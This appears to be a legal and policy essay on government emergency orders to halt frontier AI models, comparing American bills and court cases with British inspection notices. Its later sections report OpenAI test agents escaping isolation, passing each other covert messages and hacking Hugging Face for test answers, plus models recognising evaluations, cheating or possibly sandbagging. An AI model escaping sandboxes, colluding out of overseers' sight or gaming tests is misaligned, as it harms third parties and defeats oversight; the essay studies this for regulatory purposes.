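Many people suspected the government was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a risk to the military's supply chain. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's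 criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company and could give no basis for believing it would sabotage its models.

Her ruling is strong evidence that parts of the administration were willing to misuse national security powers against Anthropic. But it does not concern the June order, which came from a different department under a different law. Hegseth celebrated that order publicly, but this does not show that he caused it. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That is the hardest fact for the government to explain, given Anthropic's evidence that those models could do the same things.

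Considerable evidence suggests that the government was not only trying to hurt Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Officials asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before they ordered it to, and they lifted the ban within three weeks. They also restricted the launch of GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had agreed to supply the military on terms that Anthropic had refused. If they had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, they probably would not have held back its main competitor at the same time.

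The most likely explanation is that the jailbreak alarmed officials and the earlier feud made them less patient with Anthropic's objections. But Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the administration, could not tell what the motive was, according to the law firm Steptoe. A British business in Anthropic's position could challenge such an order without proving a motive.

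## American proposals for emergency orders and their constitutional limits

On 23 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 returned, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a federal official halt an AI model before a court rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give this power to the secretary of commerce, who issued the June order, while the shorter *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give it to the secretary of homeland security. Neither bill has become law.

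### When the commerce secretary could halt a model

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Like a prohibition notice, the order would not require the developer to have broken any law. A British inspector can issue a prohibition notice over a risk of serious injury to one person, but an emergency order would require a far greater danger. As in California's law, a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

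The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

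Most of what the eight states allege against ChatGPT would not qualify. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, for example, may harm many people, but in separate incidents.

The word "imminent" limits the secretary's power less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, "present or impending" describes the risk, not the disaster, which may be years away. A secretary could therefore act against a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon in 2029. A judge might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but courts normally follow a definition Congress has written.

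The definition would also have weakened Anthropic's best argument in June, that other companies' models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The bill excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could still have argued that help available from several rival chatbots is "publicly available" and so does not count as weapons assistance.

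The power covers development and internal use, so the secretary could stop a company from testing or using a model it has never released. The EU's AI Office may not be able to do this. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and the secretary could have halted those tests after finding that a similar escape might cause damage on the required scale.

### What an order would have to contain

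The June letter gave no facts and no conditions for lifting the ban. An emergency order would have to identify the model, describe what makes it dangerous "with reasonable particularity", and state its legal and factual basis, the timetable for compliance, the restrictions and the criteria for ending them. If the developer could remove the danger by changing something, the order would have to describe the change. This is much closer to a British notice, and with such an order Anthropic would have known in June what the government wanted.

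The secretary could restrict a model without stopping it completely. An order could cover particular users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while specified safeguards are missing. For example, the secretary could forbid a developer from offering a model to the public without a classifier that blocks a named hacking technique. Once the developer added the classifier, the ban would no longer apply, and the developer could restart without permission. A carefully drafted order of this kind would work like an improvement notice, although only for dangers that meet the catastrophic test.

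Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a developer could evade the order by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but not an unrelated person who already has a copy of an open-weight model.

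### The clock

The bill provides for two kinds of emergency order, provisional and final. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and takes effect as soon as the secretary serves it. The secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The bill sets no minimum notice period. A final order needs a full written finding, and the secretary can issue one only to replace a provisional order that is still in force.

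The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after that decision if this comes sooner. In the slowest case, the timetable is as follows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | The developer requests a hearing |
| 40 | The secretary decides |
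| 45 | A final order replaces the provisional order, and the developer can sue |
| 55 | The court must have set a schedule, if the developer sued on day 45 |
| 135 | The final order lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary could halt a model for about 135 days without renewing the order. If the developer requested its hearing on day 1, it would get a decision by day 31. The provisional order would then lapse by day 38 and a final order by day 128, a week earlier than without the prompt request. The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

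The developer might end the order sooner by asking the secretary to rescind it. The secretary must answer within 14 days, and must rescind the order if the developer has met the criteria stated in it or the danger has passed. For a company that can fix the fault quickly, this would probably be more useful than the hearing.

A developer cannot bring an ordinary court challenge until the secretary issues a final order. If the secretary never issues one, a provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June shutdown did, could escape ordinary review however mistaken it was. The secretary must send a copy to four congressional committees within three days, but has to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. A British business, by contrast, can appeal as soon as it receives a notice.

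### Who would check the secretary

The secretary would also control the hearing and could appoint the officer who runs it. The developer would see all the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. That is probably a lower standard of proof than in a British tribunal, where an inspector must show that the risk more likely than not existed.

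The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary appoints, must consult and may overrule. An expert in that post could not block an order they thought unjustified, and many people already suspect that the June order was political.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges ask whether the official considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, rather than deciding for themselves whether the model was dangerous. They normally look only at the information the official had, so a developer with new test results would have to submit them to the secretary in an application to rescind the order. A British tribunal can consider such results itself, under *Chevron*.

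A suit does not suspend the order, though the judge may. Meanwhile, a developer that defied the order could have to pay up to $10 million per violation per day. That is less than a fifth of OpenAI's daily revenue at the rate it reported in January. The criminal penalties matter more, because an executive who wilfully ignored an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The attorney general could also get an injunction without showing irreparable harm, one of the main obstacles in an ordinary civil suit.

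### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order made any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could go straight to court to stop it. This clause may be the most valuable part of the bill for developers, because officials could otherwise avoid the safeguards in section 8 by sending an export control letter.

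But whether the clause applies depends on the official's reason. In June the commerce secretary cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and could cite it again. The developer would reply that the real reason, at least in substantial part, was a fear of catastrophic cyberattacks. A court would then have to determine the government's actual reason, which would be hard if the letter contained no facts. The clause also gives no protection if an official restricts a model over a smaller danger. The government could therefore have more freedom to act against a model that might steal $100 million than against one that might cause $2 billion in damage, provided it could find another law to use.

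### No order for lesser faults

The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of an improvement notice. Unlike the state laws, the bill would let the under secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. But if a developer broke them, for example through weak security around its model weights, and nobody expected a disaster soon, the attorney general would have to sue for an injunction or a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could also sue.

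The largest developers, those that over the past three years have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI, would also have to hire a licensed private auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. At least every six months, the auditor would report on whether the company is adequately controlling catastrophic risks and recommend corrective actions. The company would have 14 days to explain what it will do, and the auditor would then have 7 days to say whether that is enough.

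This is a promising way to get expert advice, and it resembles the conversation an inspector has with a business before serving a notice. But nothing in the bill clearly obliges the company to accept the advice. The bill penalizes companies for refusing the auditor access and for failing to file the response, but not for leaving the fault in place. The under secretary could perhaps fill this gap by regulation. Otherwise, if the company rejects the advice and the danger is serious enough, the auditor must refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

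Officials would thus have three tools of increasing severity: advice, a lawsuit and an order to halt. An official who wanted a modest safeguard by the end of the month would be tempted to exaggerate the danger, because only an emergency order could impose it in time.

### Models below the computing threshold

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold measures the amount of computation used in training rather than what the model can do, so a developer with more efficient methods might build one of the world's most capable models without exceeding it. The secretary would then have no emergency power over that model, however dangerous it was.

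The under secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If training keeps getting more efficient, the threshold would need to fall to keep covering models with the same abilities. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year to produce a given level of ability. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, putting it well outside the law's scope. It would still barely exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

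The gap would hurt developers as well as the public. The clause that makes section 8 the sole federal route protects only frontier models, so officials could still send an export control letter about a model below the threshold, without the new safeguards. It would be better to define frontier models by what they can do, or at least to let the under secretary lower the threshold. A test of abilities would be harder to apply, because a developer might not know whether the law covered a model until after training it.

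If the secretary had already issued an order against a larger model, the order would normally extend to smaller models that the developer later trained on the larger model's outputs. This is only a partial remedy, because it would not help if the dangerous model was the first one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

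So the secretary has to wait for something to go wrong, but it can be much less than a catastrophe. A model hiding its actions from a monitor would qualify, even if nobody was harmed. In this respect the bill is more useful than the FRONTIER Act, because such an incident may be the only warning before a worse one. But the bill defines an unintended goal so broadly that the term could include a trivial misunderstanding. The main protection against overreaction is a rule that the order must be proportionate.

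The bill is also better suited to small interventions. It would require companies to be able to suspend a single account, cut off users or shut a system down. The department would have to consider requiring a wider range of measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company that corrected a minor or technical violation within 30 days would not have broken the law.

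However, the bill has few safeguards for the company. The secretary would not have to give it written reasons or conditions for lifting the order, and the order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill does not make it wait, so it could petition on the first day, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it might have to wait 45 days.

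| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | British prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of a catastrophe | An incident that has already happened | Risk of serious personal injury |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None | When the business fixes the stated problems |
| Must state what would end it | Yes | No | Yes |
| First independent review | Court, after a final order | Court, immediately | Tribunal, immediately |
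| Maximum penalty for defiance | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | Unlimited fine; two years in prison |

The department would impose its own fines after a hearing. A company might challenge this under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury. The government would probably rely on *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let the federal workplace safety agency impose penalties without a jury.

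The bill probably would not have covered the incident that made it famous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department could argue that the test ended when the agent broke into another company, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, but this would not satisfy the requirement that the company offer the system to others. The printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

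### Supporters, critics and prospects

The sponsors of the kill switch bill, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, argue that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and that the government needs clear authority to stop it. By August, Lieu was citing a series of hacks by rogue agents as a reason to act before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The case for the FRONTIER Act is more about consistency. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, says it will protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

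Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the talk of kill switches shows how little some people understand the technology. He said that models cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that lawmakers should require better monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He is right that monitoring is essential, because nobody can halt an attack they have not noticed. But his objection does not address the main reason for an emergency order. Anthropic had no technical difficulty in switching off Fable 5, and the argument in June was about whether it should have to and who could decide.

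The FRONTIER Act's effect on state law is also disputed. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that this clause targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep any state law giving more protection, but Broadband Breakfast had found no new bill text a week later. Lieu opposes any bill that would prevent states from going further than federal law.

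Both bills appear to be stuck in committee. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills or drafts made more progress, but none that cleared a committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That month, the Senate blocked a separate kill switch bill from Republican John Kennedy.

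The midterm elections improved the prospects for some law of this kind, though perhaps not for these two texts. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post on 18 November, and he wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse.

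Senators from both parties were working on a third proposal. It would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these details from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. As described, this is the American proposal most like the 1974 Act, because it combines something close to a general duty with a power to block releases. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

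### Stopping a business before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means a hearing first. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies. In 1908, for example, it allowed Chicago's officials to seize rotten poultry from a cold store without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards.

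The most useful case for AI is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). A 1977 law required the secretary of the interior to stop a surface mine immediately if a federal inspection showed an imminent danger to the public or a threat of significant and imminent environmental harm. The operator could then ask for temporary relief, and the secretary had five days to answer. Mining companies objected that they could lose a lot of money before anyone heard their side. A trial judge agreed and required an answer within 24 hours.

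The Supreme Court reversed this. It held that protecting public health and safety can justify acting first, and that the law's definition of danger was specific enough to limit officials' discretion. The companies had pointed to mistaken orders, but the justices replied that any regulatory system will produce some errors, and they judged the procedure by whether it could correct them promptly.

The FRONTIER Act would probably survive the same test. It requires a serious danger, gives the developer reasons and offers a hearing soon afterwards. But its safeguards are weaker than the mining law's in two ways. A mine operator could get a decision on temporary relief in five days and go to court if relief was denied, while an AI developer might wait 40 days for the result of its hearing and longer for a judge. The secretary could also issue a provisional order without an inspection or a technical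 assessment.

Two other Supreme Court cases suggest how much delay is too much. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing but had to offer a prompt one afterwards. New York's law didn't meet that requirement because the whole suspension could pass before he got a decision. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank president, partly because a grand jury had already found enough evidence to charge him with a crime.

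The bill's 30-day limit for both the hearing and the decision is well within the 90 days in *Mallen*. But no independent body would have examined the evidence against the developer, and a short provisional order might end before the hearing, much as in *Barchi*. Congress could easily reduce the risk by letting a judge consider temporary relief within a few days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company could go to court immediately but may not know the reasons for the order it is challenging.

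### Mine inspectors' withdrawal orders

American mine inspectors already use this kind of power every year. Under the Mine Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everybody out of the affected area, except the people needed to fix it. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure somebody before the operator can fix it. The inspector does not need to find a breach of the law. The order lasts until an inspector decides that the danger has gone.

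Mine operators can challenge an imminent danger order before a commission that is independent of the inspectors' department. Under the Act, neither the commission nor the courts can suspend the order during the challenge, which is stricter than the British rule on prohibition notices. Under American law, a company may therefore have to stay closed while it argues that the official was wrong.

The same Act gives inspectors a milder power for ordinary breaches. They issue a citation with a deadline for fixing the breach, and if the operator misses the deadline, they can order people out of that part of the mine. The surface mining law in *Hodel* works similarly, allowing up to 90 days to correct a fault that poses no immediate danger. Both powers are effectively improvement notices under another name. Congress could therefore fill the gap in the FRONTIER Act by following its own coal mining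 laws from almost 50 years ago, without borrowing from Britain.

Other inspectors have less power. In most American workplaces, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must ask the employer to stop voluntarily, and the government must go to court if the employer refuses. An employer that contests a citation in good faith need not correct the fault until the case is over.

Orders do not guarantee safety either. In 2009 inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, mostly for repeated serious violations, but an explosion there killed 29 men in April 2010. Each order covered part of the mine for a limited time, and the operator then resumed its earlier practices. Mine inspectors could measure methane and see coal dust, but officials have no comparably reliable way to measure a model's dangerous abilities.

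### Whether stopping a model restrains speech

A developer might have a stronger case under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are official orders that forbid speech in advance. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed that publication would endanger national security.

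If stopping a model is a prior restraint, the timetable in the FRONTIER Act is far too slow. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly allow the film or go to court, and must prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment. In a later case on imported photographs, the Court gave officials 14 days to start court proceedings. The bill would not require the government to go to court at all, and the developer might have to wait 45 days to do so.

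Much therefore depends on whether a model's output is speech. Developers can argue that they choose how a model responds, much as an editor chooses what to print, and that users have a right to receive information. The government can reply that nobody at the company writes or reads the individual response. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case involving a Character.AI chatbot, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's words were speech. Her ruling left the question open, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have settled it since.

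Even if some of a model's output is speech, the government can regulate conduct that accompanies it. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York wanted to close an adult bookshop because customers used it for prostitution. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem, since the state's objection had nothing to do with the books. An order to stop an AI agent from breaking into computers looks similar. So does an order against a company's internal use of a model to write code, at least if the danger is that the model will escape.

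This is harder to say about an order that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen, because the information itself is the danger. The government would probably have to show that the restriction was necessary and narrowly drawn. It could well do so for detailed weapons instructions, but a ban on the whole chatbot would also block millions of harmless conversations. The power to restrict particular uses, or to allow a model only with specified safeguards, is therefore important for defending the law against a constitutional challenge as well as for the developer's business.

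Publishing open weights is the most difficult case because it most resembles ordinary publishing. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence before he could publish an encryption program. In 1999 an appeal court panel held that the rules were a prior restraint on his speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the ruling is not binding. People can also read and discuss source code in a way that they cannot with billions of model weights, so a court might treat weights more like a machine.

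The last constitutional danger is retaliation, which Judge Lin found when she ruled on the government's earlier measures against Anthropic. An otherwise lawful order may be invalid if an official issued it to punish criticism. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer go to court early to claim that section 8 or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly allow an early claim that a particular order is unconstitutional. Judges often read such limits narrowly so that courts can hear constitutional claims, but a developer could not count on that and might have to stay shut down until the secretary issued a final order or let the provisional one lapse.

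## What stopping or correcting a frontier AI deployment would involve

A notice only works on someone who controls the activity, so what it can achieve depends on where the model runs. The developer can change or withdraw a hosted model for everyone at once. If a developer uses a model only inside the company, officials may not know it exists. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it.

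### Hosted models

A developer's most drastic option is to switch a hosted model off. The developer can also suspend one customer, remove one feature, block one kind of request or return all users to an earlier version.

An official can limit an order to the fault and check the result fairly easily by opening an account and using the model like any other customer.

Returning to an earlier version is attractive because the developer already knows how that version behaves in use. But it may bring back faults that the newer version fixed, and some customers' software may depend on abilities the older version lacks. It also doesn't help if every recent version has the same fault.

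### Internal use: the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to do so. The AI agents running on these models were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release.

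The attack followed weeks of warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided to let the test continue. Under the 1974 Act, an inspector probably could not have prohibited the tests, because the obvious danger was to computers and data rather than to anyone's physical safety. An AI law could allow both improvement and prohibition notices where there was a danger of a serious cyberattack.

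| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a notice could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Improvement notice: monitor the tests and decide who must stop them |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and the test continued | Prohibition notice: stop the tests |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI closed some security holes and restarted the tests | Prohibition notice: do not restart without better isolation |
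| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Too late to prevent the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed the activity, began stopping the tests and disclosed its role | Prohibition notice: do not run the model. Improvement notice: fix the way staff respond to alerts |

An improvement notice served at the end of May, with the minimum 21 days to comply, would have fallen due around 20 June, almost three weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But an appeal would have suspended it, probably until long after the attack.

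OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That might not have been enough without the right instructions to staff, given what they did with the alert on 27 June. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A notice could have made that rule compulsory in June.

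Other causes would have been harder to spot in advance. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. An inspector could have ordered OpenAI to remove the unsolved tasks, or to reward agents for giving up on a task that seemed impossible. But OpenAI identified this cause during its investigation, so an inspector in May would probably have missed it.

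A prohibition notice on OpenAI's tests would have caused fairly little disruption, since no customers depended on them. Developers run such tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so the main drawback would have been losing that information. A sensible notice would have let OpenAI continue testing in a safer environment.

A notice would still have had some use after the attack. OpenAI says it deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access (OpenAI, 2026). A prohibition notice would have made it a crime to reverse those steps before fixing the problem. It should not have required OpenAI to delete the model, because investigators may need it to work out what went wrong.

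The biggest obstacle is that an official probably would not have known about the problem in time. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not understand their significance. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. British employers must report certain dangerous occurrences, such as the collapse of a crane, even if nobody is hurt. An AI law would need a similar rule for models that escape a test environment, whether or not they do damage.

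### Open-weight models

A notice could require the publisher of an open-weight model to stop distributing it, warn its users or hold back the next version. But developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The notice could not recall existing copies, or ensure that they were fixed, because users do not have to install a corrected version.

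Officials could instead serve notices on websites that host the weights, which can stop downloads, on cloud companies, which can stop the model running on their computers, and on businesses that use the model, which can stop using it. This could keep a dangerous model out of most ordinary businesses. It would do little about a criminal with a private copy, or a publisher and hosting site in a country that ignores the order.

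The best time to act is before a model is published, because publication cannot be undone. An inspector could do so with a prohibition notice, which can cover an activity that has not started yet. But the evidence is weakest at that stage because hardly anyone outside the company has used the model, and a mistaken ban would delay a useful product.

### Two notices for one invented fault

In this invented example, Alder AI is based in London and hosts its model, Alder 4, there. Parents ask the model how much medicine to give a child. In long conversations, version 4.2 sometimes treats a weight in pounds as kilograms. For a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms), it then suggests the dose for a 44-kilogram child, which is 2.2 times the correct amount. Version 4.1 did not make this mistake.

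Assume that section 3 of the 1974 Act covers the model. An inspector could then serve two notices:

| | Prohibition notice | Improvement notice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Section 22: the activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. | Section 21: Alder is breaching section 3 by exposing the public to a risk that it could reasonably have avoided. |
| Facts relied on | Version 4.2 gave a dose 2.2 times too high in 12 of 6,000 test conversations. Hospitals have treated four children whose parents followed such advice. | Alder released version 4.2 without testing its dosing advice in long conversations, and has no procedure that requires such tests. |
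| Instruction | Stop version 4.2 from giving doses of medicine for children to users in Great Britain. | Set up the system in the schedule for testing dosing advice before each release, or take other equally effective measures. |
| Deadline | Immediate. | 28 days after service. |
| Test of compliance | Version 4.2 gives no such doses in either short or long conversations. | Alder has a written procedure, has named a person who can delay a release, and has tested the current version. |
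| Condition for lifting | Alder may restart the feature once it has corrected the error and completed 30,000 varied test conversations without a repetition, or has removed the danger in another equally effective way. | The notice ends when Alder has set up the system. |

The prohibition notice removes the immediate danger, and the improvement notice addresses why Alder missed it. Neither stops the model from answering other questions. Alder could comply with the prohibition notice within hours by sending questions about children's medicine to version 4.1.

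The figure of 30,000 comes from a standard statistical calculation. If the model still made the error once in every 10,000 conversations, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 30,000. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. The original rate was 12 in 6,000, or 1 in 500.

Passing this test would not show that the feature was safe. If British parents ask for 300,000 doses a month, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce 30 dangerous answers a month. Alder could probably lower the error rate at little cost by having ordinary calculator software convert the weight and work out the dose, so it would struggle to argue that this precaution was not reasonably practicable.

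### Where drafting becomes difficult

An official enforcing a law like California's SB 53 probably couldn't serve either notice, even if the legislature authorized them. A few overdoses would not legally count as a catastrophe, and even if the danger were far greater, the official would have to find a promise in the developer's own framework that the developer had broken. A promise to test every release in 10,000 long conversations would be easy to enforce. If the developer had promised only "appropriate testing", the two sides would mainly argue about what it had considered appropriate.

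Faults with no known lasting fix are difficult to deal with under any law. Alder's error has a simple cause, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak can expect users to find another. An order to make the model impossible to jailbreak would be useless because nobody knows how to comply. An inspector could instead require a system for finding new jailbreaks, with a deadline for responding to each one, much like a maintenance system for a machine guard.

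A prohibition notice for such a fault could become a permanent ban if it could be lifted only once the fault was completely fixed. A better notice would state which precautions would make the remaining risk acceptable. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during hacking tests, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The model had not changed, so a notice could have allowed tests only under those conditions.

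Even so, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If a model had tried to break out in 1 run in 50, it would still try in 1 run in 5,000, or 20 times in 100,000 runs. The inspector would have to decide how many of those attempts other safeguards could stop, and with what confidence.

### What an inspector's opinion could rest on

An inspector can see that a trench has no supports, but would have to judge an AI model mostly from tests, incident reports and the developer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. British law already requires one for offshore oil installations, and nuclear sites need one too.

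Tests are the obvious starting point, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the institute's finding that, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

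The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they consider that they might be being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these results very tentative, but they show how a compliance test can mislead. If a notice required a cheating rate below 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass with that sentence and fail without it.

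*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. These findings differ from peralice's, but the two may be compatible, since peralice's extra sentence also told the model what the test was about.

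So test results may exaggerate a model's danger or conceal it, and safety researchers worry more about concealment. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests might appear harmless until its release. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, adds that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

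This makes tests more useful to an inspector for imposing a notice than for lifting one. If a model does something dangerous even though it may have detected the test, the inspector has at least a reason to look further, but good behaviour is much less informative. A developer that appealed with excellent test results, as Chevron did with its metalwork, could therefore have a weaker case than it seemed. But the inspector would still have to prove the risk, and the possibility that the model behaved well only because it detected the test would not be proof.

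Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI inspector could examine records of real use, with protection for users' privacy, or build tests that a model cannot tell apart from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models can tell tests from real work, which could help an inspector decide how much weight to give a test result.

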